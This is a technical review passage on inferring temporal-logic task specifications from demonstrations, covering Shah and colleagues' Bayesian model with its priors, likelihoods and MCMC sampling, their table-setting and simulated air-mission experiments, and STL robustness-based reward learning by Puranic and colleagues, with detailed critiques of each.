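- The *several-chains* prior shuffles the subtasks and cuts the sequence after each one with probability 0.3. Order matters within each piece but not between pieces.
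- The *tree* prior adds the subtasks one at a time, and each either starts a new tree or joins an existing one. A subtask must come before everything below it in its tree, and separate branches don't constrain each other.

### Two likelihoods

A formula with $N$ clauses has $2^N$ possible combinations of true and false clauses, and a trace satisfies the formula only if all $N$ are true. Shah and colleagues treat the combinations as equally likely. On that assumption, somebody who pays no attention to the task satisfies the formula with probability $2^{-N}$, as if each clause were the toss of a fair coin. Their *complexity-based* likelihood rewards a formula in inverse proportion to this probability:

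$$\Pr(\xi \mid \varphi) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} 2^{N} & \text{if } \xi \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\[2pt] \varepsilon & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ is small, and they set it with the aim that one violation would cancel four successes.

This is a version of the size principle from Tenenbaum's work on how people learn concepts. If a demonstrator visits place 1 before place 2 in all ten attempts, each attempt doubles the odds that the formula includes the clause "1 before 2", and all ten multiply them by 1,024. If the prior made the formula with this clause 100 times less probable than the one without it, seven attempts would be enough to make it the more probable of the two.

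Shah and colleagues point out that their likelihood matches the 2018 maximum-entropy model for a demonstrator who almost always succeeds. With a success rate $p$ close to 1 and a chance rate $q = 2^{-N}$, that model's factor of $p/q$ for a successful trace is $2^N$. The difference is that the maximum-entropy learner computes $q$ from the environment, while this one counts clauses. (The extended version prints the prior inside the product over demonstrations, which would count it once per demonstration. The 2018 paper has this right.)

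For comparison, Shah and colleagues test a *complexity-independent* likelihood, which assigns probability $1-\varepsilon$ to a trace that satisfies the formula and $\varepsilon$ to one that doesn't. Formulas that fit the demonstrations equally well then have the same likelihood, so only the prior can distinguish them.

The choice of likelihood has a large effect in a task with five conditions and four subtasks in a fixed order, where every demonstration obeys all of them. Once the demonstrations have ruled out the other orders, the learner still has to decide which of the nine conditions and subtasks belong in the formula. Each has a prior probability of 0.8 of belonging, or odds of 4 to 1. Under the complexity-independent likelihood, these odds stay the same however many demonstrations there are, and the full formula has a posterior probability of $0.8^9$, about 13 percent. Under the complexity-based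 likelihood, five demonstrations raise the odds for each to 128 to 1, and the full formula's posterior probability to about 93 percent.

With enough successful demonstrations, the complexity-based learner infers nearly every clause that all the demonstrations satisfy. It therefore treats any habit the demonstrators share as part of the task. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) warn in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* that learning from demonstrations alone can leave a robot with too many constraints.

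### Where counting clauses goes wrong

Redundant clauses can raise a formula's likelihood. The clause "not 2 until 1" can hold only if subtask 1 happens, so it already implies "eventually 1". Adding "eventually 1" to a formula with that clause doesn't change which traces satisfy it, but it doubles the likelihood of every demonstration. For four subtasks in a fixed order, three of the four "eventually" clauses are redundant in this way. Including them multiplies the likelihood by 8 per demonstration, or by 32,768 over five demonstrations.

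Adding a clause also raises the likelihood when the clause doesn't apply. If a dinner has no dessert, the rule "if there is dessert, put out the spoon" holds automatically, and the likelihood still doubles. Five dinners without dessert multiply the odds of the rule by 32, although none of them shows what the demonstrator does with the spoon when there is dessert. In the maximum-entropy model, the rule would not change the chance rate at such a dinner, so the dinner would not raise the rule's odds.

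The coin-toss assumption also gives every clause equal weight. A demonstrator is more likely to avoid one small hazard in a large room by accident than to visit a particular spot by accident, but each clause contributes a factor of two to the likelihood.

### Leaving out dynamics and actions

In return for these errors, the learner needs no transition probabilities and no record of what the demonstrator tried to do. It can work with tracked positions of real objects, and the same likelihood applies to any domain with suitable propositions. The likelihood is also simple to compute, since the learner only checks whether each trace satisfies the formula and counts the clauses.

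This is a problem when an attempt fails. For the single wind-blown attempt from which the causal model recovered the task, Shah and colleagues' likelihood would give $\varepsilon$ to "avoid red", to "reach yellow" and to both together, because the trace violates all three. The three would tie, and "true" would rank above them. A NIPS reviewer of *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018) asked how the method would behave when actions have random outcomes. None of the synthetic experiments tests this.

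Detours, which DISS uses as evidence, also carry no information in this model, because a trace that satisfies a formula gets the factor $2^N$ regardless of the demonstrator's route.

The extended version can use failures if they are labelled. Of the $2^N$ combinations of satisfied and violated clauses, $2^N - 1$ violate the formula, so a trace labelled unacceptable gets the factor $2^N/(2^N-1)$ if it violates the formula and $\varepsilon$ if it satisfies it. The first factor is 2 for a formula with one clause and 1.001 for a formula with ten. A labelled failure therefore counts heavily against formulas it satisfies, but barely distinguishes between longer formulas it violates.

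### Sampling formulas with a random walk

To compute a posterior probability exactly, a learner must sum prior times likelihood over all candidate formulas. With five conditions and five subtasks, the several-chains prior covers 513,024 formulas, and the number grows quickly with more subtasks. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) avoids the sum by walking at random from formula to formula. A suitable rule for accepting or rejecting each step makes the time the walk spends on a formula proportional to its posterior probability.

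Suppose there are only two formulas, A and B, and A is three times as probable as B. At each step the program proposes a move to the other formula. Under the Metropolis–Hastings rule, it always accepts a move from B to A and accepts a move from A to B with probability one third. In the long run, moves in the two directions balance, so the program spends three quarters of its steps on A and one quarter on B. It needs only the ratio of the two probabilities, and the sum over all candidates cancels from that ratio.

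If the program draws each proposal $\varphi'$ from the prior, plausible formulas come up more often, and the prior has already had its effect. The probability of accepting a move away from the current formula $\varphi$ then depends only on the likelihoods:

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{\Pr(X \mid \varphi')}{\Pr(X \mid \varphi)}\right)$$

Shah and colleagues describe drawing proposals from the prior, but they give the acceptance ratio as a ratio of posteriors rather than likelihoods, which would count the prior twice. The error probably affects only their explanation, since they used existing software for the sampling.

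Their example has two subtasks and two demonstrations. Suppose the current formula is "do both, in any order", which has two clauses, and the proposal adds "1 before 2". If both demonstrations did subtask 1 first, the current formula has likelihood $4 \times 4 = 16$ and the proposal has $8 \times 8 = 64$. The walk always accepts the proposal, and would accept a move back with probability $1/4$. If the second demonstration did subtask 2 first, the proposal's likelihood is only $8\varepsilon$, and the walk accepts it with probability $\varepsilon/2$.

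The first steps of a walk depend on where it started, so the user discards some of them, which is called *burn-in*. Shah and colleagues wrote their model in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language. Their program draws a random formula and scores it against the data, and WebPPL supplies the sampling algorithm. They took 10,000 samples with 100 as burn-in.

Each formula's share of the walk's samples estimates its posterior probability. A formula that accounts for 3,000 of 10,000 samples has an estimated posterior probability of 0.3, and the most frequent formula is the estimated MAP formula.

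### Reading the posterior

Shah, Wadhwania and Shah illustrate such a posterior with a small table-setting task. One formula, with probability 0.7, requires that the fork never goes on the table and that the bowl eventually does. A stricter formula, with probability 0.3, adds that the bowl must wait for the plate. (They write that satisfying the looser formula guarantees satisfying the stricter one, which is the wrong way round.)

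The probability that an attempt is acceptable is the total probability of the formulas it satisfies. A robot that puts down the plate and then the bowl satisfies both formulas, so its attempt is acceptable with probability 1. If it puts down the bowl alone, it satisfies only the looser formula, and the probability is 0.7. If it places the fork, the probability is 0. A learner that keeps only the MAP formula would treat the bowl alone as correct and ignore the 0.3 probability that it is not.

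Shah, Wadhwania and Shah also use the posterior to decide what to ask the teacher. The robot performs the attempt whose acceptability is most uncertain, and the teacher judges it. In the table-setting example, the robot would put down the bowl alone, because the teacher's answer settles whether the plate matters. In their simulations, this method gave formulas at least as similar to the true task as those learned from demonstrations alone. It also addresses the problem of shared habits, since the robot can do something no demonstrator did and learn whether the difference matters.

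### Three synthetic tasks

Shah and colleagues first tested the method on an agent moving in a two-dimensional space with waypoints to visit and threats to avoid. The waypoints stay in place, but five threats appear at new random positions in every demonstration. If a threat covers a waypoint, the agent doesn't have to visit it. A program controls the agent and always follows the true task, so the experiments contain no failed demonstrations and don't test the value of $\varepsilon$.

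They measured success by the *Jaccard index*, the number of clauses that the inferred and true formulas share divided by the number that appear in either. If the true formula has 15 clauses, leaving one out gives 0.93. Reversing one ordering gives an only slightly lower 0.875 (14 shared clauses out of 16), but the resulting formula rejects every correct attempt in which both waypoints are accessible. The formula with the missing clause accepts all of those attempts.

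| Scenario | True ordering | Result with the complexity-based likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four waypoints in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Several-chains prior recovers the exact formula with more demonstrations; tree prior does better with few but hasn't recovered it at 30 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 5 in order; 2 and 4 at any time | True formula among the five most probable from 10 demonstrations, with either prior |
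| 3 | Five waypoints in any order | True formula is the MAP formula from 10 demonstrations, with either prior |

Shah and colleagues compared the two likelihoods in the first scenario, using the single-chain prior. The complexity-based likelihood came closer to the full formula, and its posterior concentrated on fewer formulas as the number of demonstrations grew. The complexity-independent posterior did not concentrate and favoured simpler formulas that left out parts of the task. This fits the calculation above, in which the odds for each clause stay at 4 to 1.

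In the third scenario, more demonstrations let the learner drop orderings that the task doesn't require. If the agent visits the waypoints in random order, all five demonstrations will put a given pair in the same order with probability 1/16. Ten pairs therefore produce about 0.6 accidental orderings on average, and the likelihood boosts each one 32-fold. After ten demonstrations, the average falls to 0.02. But people are unlikely to choose the order at random, and an agent that always visits the nearest waypoint first would keep producing the same accidental orderings.

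### What the priors and the sampler contribute

Shah and colleagues attribute the differences between the tree prior and the several-chains prior to the tree prior's bias towards longer chains, but their printed settings imply the opposite. For five subtasks, the several-chains prior produces 5.2 ordered pairs on average and the tree prior only 1.3, because the settings make a new subtask much more likely to start its own tree than to join another. Either they used settings other than the printed ones, or the differences have another cause.

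The tree prior's failure in the first scenario also needs another explanation. Under the printed settings, this prior gives the correct chain of four a probability of about one in 170,000. Every other ordering that fits the demonstrations has at least one clause fewer, so 30 demonstrations are at least $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times as likely under the correct chain. Under the exact posterior, the correct chain would therefore be more than 6,000 times as probable as all the others combined. If the software followed the published description, the random walk must have failed to find it.

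A walk of 10,000 steps can visit at most 2 percent of 513,024 formulas, so its success depends on how each step proposes the next formula. If every step drew a whole new formula from the several-chains prior, the walk would propose the true formula of the second scenario only two or three times in a run. Changing one part of the current formula at a time would make the true formula much easier to reach, but neither version of the paper specifies which moves the sampler made or reports a check that longer walks gave the same answer.

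For tasks this small, one could avoid sampling. The second scenario has 30 possible clauses (five conditions, five subtasks and 20 ordered pairs), and a demonstration satisfies a formula exactly when it satisfies every clause in the formula. A program could check the 30 clauses against each demonstration once and then score all 513,024 formulas by looking up the results. This becomes impractical as the number of subtasks grows, since ten subtasks allow about 59 million sets of chains.

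The reported running times on a desktop computer were 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. Both are about a hundredth of a second per sample per demonstration, so the time grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations. Shah and colleagues count the fixed running time as an advantage of MCMC, but a walk that stops after 10,000 steps has not necessarily found the most probable formulas.

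### The comparison with TempLogIn

The only baseline in these experiments was TempLogIn (Kong, Jones and Belta, 2017), which searches for signal temporal logic formulas that separate good examples from bad ones. It has to examine every formula of one length before moving on to the next. With a limit of three clauses, it took 33 minutes and returned formulas that captured none of the three behaviours in the template. With limits of five and ten clauses, it had not finished when Shah and colleagues stopped it after 24 hours.

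The comparison favours the Bayesian method in two ways. TempLogIn must infer which regions of the signal matter, while the Bayesian learner receives the waypoints and threats as propositions. TempLogIn also needs bad examples, which the programmed agent doesn't produce, and Shah and colleagues don't describe the ones they gave it. The result shows that exhaustive search is too slow for formulas of this length, but not which method would infer the task better from the same information.

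Another NIPS reviewer called the experiments very weak and far too simple to show the value of the method. Another objection was that the results came from a single run, although demonstrations vary between people and between attempts. A useful suggestion in the reviews was to combine the three priors into one by picking each with probability one third. Shah and colleagues left the single-chain prior out of the second scenario because it couldn't generate the true formula. A learner facing an unknown task couldn't exclude a prior on those grounds, but with a combined prior it could use the data to infer which of the three fits best.

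### Later work

Shah and colleagues identify the work of Sobti, Shome and Kavraki (2023) as a direct extension of their method. Sobti, Shome and Kavraki change the environment between demonstrations to draw out more informative behaviour. This could help with rules that don't apply in a given demonstration, because the learner can, for example, arrange a dinner with dessert. The extension doesn't change how the likelihood counts clauses.

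More recent work on learning temporal formulas has tended to look for a single best formula instead of sampling from a posterior. To allow for sensor errors, Fahim and colleagues consider a group of traces near each recorded one and use an optimisation solver to find the shortest formula that agrees with at least one trace in each group. They report that, under such errors, their formulas are closer to the true ones than those found by other LTL learners. Their preference for short formulas is the reverse of the complexity-based likelihood's, and it works only when there are negative examples, because the shortest formula that fits positive examples alone is "true".

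*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) introduces PriTL, which puts a probability inside the formula. For the task "reach $a$, then $b$", PriTL inferred from 10 samples that the system reaches $b$ with probability above 0.97. From larger samples it also inferred that the system reaches $a$ with probability above 0.94, but it did not recover the order. These probabilities describe how often the system satisfies a formula. PriTL doesn't report a posterior probability, which would describe how probable it is that the learner has identified the right task.

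Other papers question whether a learner should receive its propositions in advance. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (2024) objects that temporal logic methods assume a true-or-false description of the world at every time step, and infers subgoals from the demonstrations instead. *LATMOS* (2025) similarly criticizes handcrafted propositions and learns an automaton directly from sequences of observations. Shah and colleagues list the same limitation and propose a hierarchical Bayesian model that would infer the propositions and the formula together. The learner would then also be uncertain whether a trace had reached a waypoint, and the likelihood would have to separate the demonstrator's mistakes from errors in the learner's own labels.

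## Testing the Bayesian model on table setting and simulated air missions

The programmed agent in the synthetic tasks always followed the true formula. Shah and colleagues also tested their model on two messier datasets: recordings of people setting a dinner table, and simulated air-combat missions that an expert had judged.

### Seventy-one dinner tables

Six participants set the table in four configurations, which called for different pieces depending on the food. They produced 71 demonstrations, about three per person for each configuration. The eight pieces were a dinner plate, a smaller appetizer plate, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a glass and a mug. Each had one correct position, marked on the table. The participants also had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece.

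A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the demonstrators' wrists, and a labelling function turned the recordings into true-or-false statements. A piece counted as placed when its position and rotation fell within fixed tolerances of the marked spot. A demonstrator broke the centrepiece rule if either wrist entered a region around the centrepiece. Eight other statements, fixed before each demonstration, specified which pieces the meal required.

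The true formula has twelve clauses. One protects the centrepiece, eight require the pieces that the meal calls for, and three put the dinner plate before the small plate and both before the bowl. These three pieces stack, so they are hard to place in another order. The harder part for the learner was to avoid inferring an order for the other pairs of pieces, since eight pieces form 28 pairs and the task leaves the order of 25 of them free.

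Shah and colleagues drew random subsets of the demonstrations and ran the inference with the several-chains prior and the tree prior. The 2018 paper reports that the model identified the true formula in every case with the several-chains prior. The extended version reports only that the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the tree prior, the inferred formulas contained orderings that the task doesn't require. Even with all 71 demonstrations, the MAP formula included one, requiring the fork to go down before the spoon.

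### A habit that became a rule

Shah and colleagues reviewed the recordings and found that only four of the 71 demonstrations broke this order. Each of the other 67 had doubled the odds of the clause. The researchers had intended one violation to cancel four successes, and at that rate the four violations cancel only 16 of the 67 successes.

The model cannot represent habits. Under its coin-toss assumption, a clause that the demonstrators aren't following would almost never hold 67 times out of 71. But people may pick up the nearest piece next, or follow the order in which they learned to lay a table, and either habit could make a clause hold that often.

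The model also treats the 71 demonstrations as independent, although each person set the table about twelve times and probably did it in much the same way each time. Suppose each participant picked a random order for the five pieces outside the stack and always used it. All six people would place any given pair in the same order with probability 1/32. There are ten pairs, so about 0.3 accidental orderings would appear on average, however often each person repeated the task. The model would count all 71 demonstrations as independent evidence for any such ordering.

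Some of the 67 demonstrations may not show a habit, because the clause also holds automatically at any meal that doesn't need a fork.

Shah and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulations for their work on interactive training. A learner given only demonstrations sometimes became confident in formulas far from the true one. They suggest that repeated identical demonstrations led it to an over-constrained formula.

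### Two errors with the same score

The MAP formula with the fork rule has thirteen clauses, twelve of which are correct, so its Jaccard index is 0.92. Shah and colleagues class orderings like the fork rule as "extra" rather than incorrect, because a robot that obeys them still sets the table properly.

It does so with less freedom, because requiring the fork before the spoon rules out half of the 6,720 orders in which the eight pieces can go down while respecting the stack. If something hides the fork, the robot can't place the spoon either. A robot that used the formula to judge other people's work would also reject four of the demonstrations it had learned from, all of which Shah and colleagues treat as acceptable.

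A missing ordering can produce the same score and do far more damage. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) trained a robot arm to act on the posterior from 30 of the table-setting demonstrations. The posterior contained 25 formulas. The true one was the fourth most probable, and the most probable one lacked one of the true orderings. If that was its only error, it had eleven of the twelve correct clauses and also scored 0.92.

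A robot that followed only this formula broke the true order in 8 of 20 runs on the physical arm and in about half of 20,000 simulated runs. The abstracts of both versions report a similarity above 90 percent for the inference, but a robot can still fail half the time at that level of similarity.

Shah and colleagues also trained the robot to maximise the total probability of the formulas it satisfied. It made no ordering errors in 20 physical runs and three in 20,000 simulated ones. But the simulated runs used only 1,962 different orders, less than a third of the valid ones, because a robot that tries to satisfy 25 formulas at once has to obey extra orderings that only some of them contain. When they kept only the three most probable formulas, the robot used 4,882 orders and made 13 errors.

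The low rank of the true formula is hard to explain. If all 30 recordings followed the ordering missing from the looser formula, that clause alone would make them about a billion times as likely under the true formula as under the looser one. The looser formula doesn't seem to have had extra orderings to compensate, because the robot that followed it used more than 10,000 different orders. Either some recordings broke the stacking order, perhaps through tracking errors, or the random walk had not settled, which is also a likely explanation for the tree prior's failure in the first synthetic task.

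In a later user study by Shah and colleagues, the robot could also ask questions. Each of 27 people taught it to place up to five pieces by giving two demonstrations and then judging three of its attempts. In the first task, where every piece had to go on the table, the learner ranked the true formula as most probable for 14 of 21 people. In the second, the fork and knife were optional, so the learner had to avoid treating a teacher's choice as a requirement. It found the true formula for two of six people. None of the robots set the table incorrectly in their final tests, which fits the view that extra clauses restrict a robot without making it fail. The study had no group that taught by demonstration alone, so it can't show how much the questions helped.

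### Learning from labelled missions

A NIPS reviewer objected that the tasks in Shah and colleagues' 2018 paper don't fit its motivation, which was that apprentices can judge a job before they can do it. The air missions in the extended version fit it better, because the learner only has to judge attempts, not carry out the task.

The missions simulate large-force exercises, which are training games for combat pilots. Eighteen friendly aircraft face a varying number of enemy aircraft and ground-based threats. Eight of the friendly aircraft are escorts, eight attack air defences, and two are strike aircraft that must hit a ground target within a set time window. Shah and colleagues simulated 24 missions with different outcomes. An expert acting as mission commander then judged whether each mission achieved three objectives: gaining and maintaining air superiority, destroying the target within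 the window, and keeping friendly losses to 25 percent or less.

The model therefore learned from both failures and successes, and inferred a separate formula for each objective. Successes enter the likelihood as before. A labelled failure contributes a factor of $\varepsilon$ if it satisfies the formula and $2^N/(2^N-1)$ if it violates it. The second factor is close to 1 for long formulas, and Shah and colleagues note that the likelihood is then almost the same as the complexity-independent one.

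Successes favour longer formulas, and failures count against formulas loose enough to accept them. Only a success that violates an unnecessary clause gives strong evidence against that clause. Suppose a six-clause formula correctly classifies ten successes and eight failures, and a seventh clause happens to hold in all ten successes. Adding the seventh clause multiplies the likelihood by 2 for each success and by 0.992 for each failure, or by about 960 overall. The failures barely count against the extra clause because the stricter formula still rejects all of them.

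Failed missions can even lead the model to add superfluous clauses. If the six-clause formula wrongly accepts one failed mission, adding any clause that the mission violated removes the penalty, even if the clause is unrelated to the objective.

### The scores in missions

Shah and colleagues used four-fold cross-validation. They split the missions into four groups of six and predicted the expert's labels for each group using a model learned from the other 18 missions. They compared these predictions with those of recurrent neural networks, which process a time series step by step. The networks all received the same propositions as the Bayesian learner, and half of them were also trained to identify the phases of the mission.

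The measure was the weighted F1 score. The F1 score for one label combines the share of predictions of that label that are right with the share of missions deserving that label that receive it. The weighted version averages the scores for "achieved" and "failed" according to how common each label is. The table gives the scores with the several-chains prior, followed in parentheses by the number of missions out of 24 that each method judged correctly, calculated from the scores.

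| Objective | Recurrent networks, unseen missions | Bayesian model, unseen missions | Bayesian model, missions used for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air superiority | 0.533 (16) | 0.674 (16) | 0.959 (23) |
| Destroy the target | 0.533 (16) | 0.712 (17) | 0.918 (22) |
| Limit friendly losses | 0.481 (15) | 0.877 (21) | 0.959 (23) |

All four networks had identical scores, and a program that always gave the same answer would get those scores too. If 16 of 24 missions share a label, guessing it every time earns an F1 score of 0.8 for that label and zero for the other, which averages to 0.533 when weighted by the number of missions with each label. Shah and colleagues noticed that the networks tended to predict whichever outcome was more common in the training data. The networks failed even on the missions they had trained on, so they are no stronger a baseline than a constant guess.

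The Bayesian model clearly beat that guess only on the third objective, with 21 correct answers instead of 15. On air superiority it was right no more often, but it recognised some missions with each label, which raises the F1 score. On the second objective it got one more mission right. The tree prior scored the same on the first and third objectives and 0.676 on the second. Shah and colleagues suggest that its bias towards longer chains caused the difference, but only one mission separates the two results.

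The last column measures how well the MAP formulas fit the 24 missions that the learner had already seen, so it can't show how they would do on a new mission. For air superiority, the count falls from 23 to 16 when the learner has to predict missions it hasn't seen. Shah's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, describes the model as having "a high degree of alignment" with the expert. On unseen missions, that description fits the third objective at most.

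The test would have been stronger with another method that learns from labelled examples. Shah and colleagues could have used TempLogIn, their baseline for the synthetic tasks, because it needs both good and bad examples and both were available here. A decision tree over the same propositions would also have been easy to add.

### Conditions that the objectives didn't need

The MAP formulas are readable, so Shah and colleagues could compare them with the objectives. For air superiority, the formula required that friendly losses stay low, that no strike aircraft be fired on or shot down, and that the enemy lose 75 percent of its fighters. It also required friendly forces to shoot down half the enemy aircraft before the strike aircraft released their weapons. Shah and colleagues consider most of these requirements consistent with air superiority.

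The formula for destroying the target required hitting it and also required friendly forces to shoot down every enemy aircraft before the time window closed, which Shah and colleagues say seems unnecessary. The formula for limiting losses required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and 75 percent of the enemy fighters to be lost, though a mission could meet the objective without either. Shah and colleagues attribute these conditions to how often they occurred in missions that achieved the objective. As with the fork and the spoon, a clause that is true in successful attempts raises the likelihood, whatever the reason. A person can read the formula and delete such a clause, which is not possible with a recurrent network.

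People did much of the inference before the learner started. Experts helped to choose its eleven propositions, and Shah and colleagues decided which could be conditions to maintain and which could be events to bring about. One proposition was that the target had been hit. Another was that friendly losses had not reached 25 percent, which is almost exactly the third objective. A formula with only that condition should agree with the expert on nearly every mission. The learner added other conditions and misjudged three unseen missions, all with the more common label. An overly strict formula would make this kind of error if most of the missions had achieved the objective.

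## Ranking good and bad demonstrations by signal temporal logic robustness

In the air missions, an expert had to say which attempts had failed. If someone has already written the formula, a program can sort the attempts and, for signals such as position or speed, measure by how much each one passed or failed. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, is a language for such formulas. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses STL to learn from a handful of demonstrations, including bad ones. In this method the user supplies the formulas and the learner infers a reward, whereas the learners described so far infer the formula.

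### Robustness by hand

LTL formulas are built from true-or-false statements such as "the tile is red". STL instead uses inequalities about a signal, such as "the distance to the obstacle is at least 1", and attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. For example, $G_{[0,10]}$ means "always during the next ten seconds" and $F_{[0,10]}$ means "at some moment during the next ten seconds".

To compute robustness, one writes each inequality as $f(x(t)) \ge 0$, where $x(t)$ is the signal at time $t$, and works outwards from the value of $f$:

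$$\rho(f \ge 0,\, t) = f(x(t)), \qquad \rho(\neg\varphi,\, t) = -\rho(\varphi, t), \qquad \rho(\varphi \wedge \psi,\, t) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi, t),\, \rho(\psi, t)\big)$$

$$\rho(G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\, t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\, t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t'), \qquad \rho(F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\, t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\, t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')$$

$$\rho(\varphi\; U_{[a,b]}\;\psi,\, t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\, t+b]} \min\Big(\rho(\psi, t'),\, \min_{t'' \in [t,\, t')} \rho(\varphi, t'')\Big)$$

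A positive result means that the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative result means that it violates it.

Suppose a robot drives four metres in a straight line to its goal at one metre per second. An obstacle stands 1.5 metres to the side of the halfway point.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the obstacle | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| The same, minus 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
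| Distance to the goal | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 minus this distance | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

For "always stay at least 1 metre from the obstacle", the robustness is the smallest number in the second row, 0.5. The whole route could shift up to half a metre towards the obstacle without breaking the rule. For "eventually come within 1 metre of the goal", the robustness is the largest number in the last row, 1. The robustness of both formulas together is the smaller of these two values, 0.5.

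Robustness is computed with a minimum and a maximum, so it depends on a single moment. A robot that is half a metre from the obstacle for one second scores −0.5, the same as a robot that stays at that distance throughout. Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost would distinguish them because it counts the time steps at which the robot is too close.

Robustness is even less informative when a formula refers to something that is either on or off. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) gives the example of two robots that both fail to reach a switch. Each gets a robustness of −1, although one was moving towards the switch and the other away.

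### From formulas to a reward

In the 2021 method, the user writes several formulas and marks each as hard (a safety rule, for example) or soft (a preference about performance). The user also arranges them in a graph, with an arrow from each formula to any that depends on it. A formula's weight is the total number of formulas minus the number of its ancestors, which are the formulas it depends on directly or indirectly. If "reach the goal" depends on "avoid obstacles", and "be quick" depends on both, then the weights are 3 for avoiding obstacles, 2 for reaching the goal and 1 for being quick.

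A demonstration's score is the weighted sum of its robustness values. These values have to be normalised first because formulas can have very different scales. A speed might run to 60, for instance, and a steering angle to 1.6. One way to normalise them is with tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The table below applies this to the straight route and three invented variants, with weight 2 for the obstacle and weight 1 for the goal.

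| Demonstration | Robustness, obstacle | Robustness, goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.5 | 1 | 1.69 |
| To the goal, passing 0.7 m from the obstacle | −0.3 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Straight, but stopping halfway | 0.5 | −1 | 0.16 |
| To the goal, passing 0.5 m from the obstacle | −0.5 | 1 | −0.16 |

The weighted sum lets success on one formula make up for failure on another. The route that passes 0.7 metres from the obstacle breaks the safety rule, but it ranks just above the one where the robot stopped halfway without breaking any safety rule. If the minimum replaced the sum, both would have negative scores.

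The learner therefore can't tell from the scores alone which parts of a demonstration to copy. It spreads a good demonstration's reward along the path, giving more towards the end. If the reward rises evenly, the five recorded points of the straight route get 0.34, 0.67, 1.01, 1.35 and 1.69, so a robot that learns from this reward has a reason to keep moving towards the goal. The learner penalises a bad demonstration only at the states that broke a rule, which for the last route in the table could be just the point closest to the obstacle. It then ranks the demonstrations by score and combines their rewards according to rank, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a robot on the result.

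This approach uses failures more carefully than most of the methods above. A demonstration that fails at one point can teach the learner where not to go without making the rest of the route look bad, but only because the user's formulas identify the failure.

The method doesn't infer a formula, and it uses no candidate formulas, prior or posterior. Its scores aren't probabilities, so scores of 1.69 and 0.16 don't mean that one demonstration is ten times as likely as the other. The scores also depend on the units. Recording the distances in centimetres without rescaling them would raise the straight route's score from 1.69 to 3.00. Any likelihood built from robustness needs a further assumption about how often people produce demonstrations with a given score.

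### The comparison with inverse reinforcement learning

Puranic and colleagues tested their method on grids and on environments from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test problems for reinforcement learning. They report that it outperformed inverse reinforcement learning based on maximum causal entropy, the principle that Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia applied to formulas. In later papers, the group reports that it also needed fewer demonstrations.

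But only the STL method started with a description of the task. Its formulas stated that the agent should avoid obstacles and reach the goal, and which of the two mattered more. Inverse reinforcement learning had to infer this from behaviour, and may have used many of its demonstrations to do so. The comparison suggests that a written formula can replace some demonstrations, but it doesn't show that the STL method learns more from each one. A reward computed from the formulas alone would have been a more informative baseline, since other researchers had used robustness as a reward without demonstrations as early as 2016.

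Later in 2021, the same group extended the method beyond grids in a journal letter, *Learning From Demonstrations Using Signal Temporal Logic in Stochastic and Continuous Domains*. In a continuous space, two demonstrations almost never pass through the same point, so rewards attached only to recorded points would be zero nearly everywhere. The extended method also gives rewards to random samples around each recorded state, then fits a neural network to the rewards. In a simulated driving task, the group used eight demonstrations, two of them bad.

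### Learning the weights from the demonstrations

Ordering many formulas by hand is impractical. *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2022) introduced PeGLearn, an algorithm that builds the graph from the demonstrations. The user still has to write the formulas.

For each demonstration, PeGLearn compares the normalised robustness of every pair of formulas. If the values differ by more than a small threshold, it draws an arrow from the higher-scoring formula to the lower, weighted by the difference. It then averages the arrow weights over all demonstrations. Where two formulas have arrows in both directions, it subtracts the smaller weight from the larger and keeps the remainder if it exceeds the threshold. Each formula's weight follows from its number of ancestors, as before.

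Apart from the threshold, this amounts to sorting the formulas by average robustness, with the highest weight going to the formula that the demonstrators satisfied by the widest margin. Puranic and colleagues justify this by assuming that the demonstrators' performance reflects their intentions. They also assume that at least one demonstration satisfies every formula.

With imperfect demonstrators, this rule can reverse the priorities. Suppose the learner receives two of the routes in the table, the straight one and the one that passes half a metre from the obstacle. Both reach the goal, so the goal formula has the higher robustness in each, and the learned graph gives it weight 2 and the obstacle formula weight 1, the opposite of the user's graph. Under the learned weights, the route that broke the safety rule scores 1.06 instead of −0.16. If demonstrators keep failing at something because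 it is difficult, the algorithm gives it a lower weight.

The paper proves that if one demonstration is at least as good as another on every formula, its total score is at least as high. This follows from the weights being positive, so it holds even for a graph with the wrong priorities. The result does not cover the harder case, in which one demonstration is safer and the other faster.

### Tests of the learned graphs

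On the grid and driving tasks from the earlier papers, the learned graphs led to behaviour similar to that from the hand-made ones. Puranic and colleagues report that their method needed at least four times fewer demonstrations than inverse reinforcement learning. In grids where moves were partly random, robots trained with learned graphs succeeded in 80 percent of 100 trials, and robots trained with the user's graphs in 81 percent.

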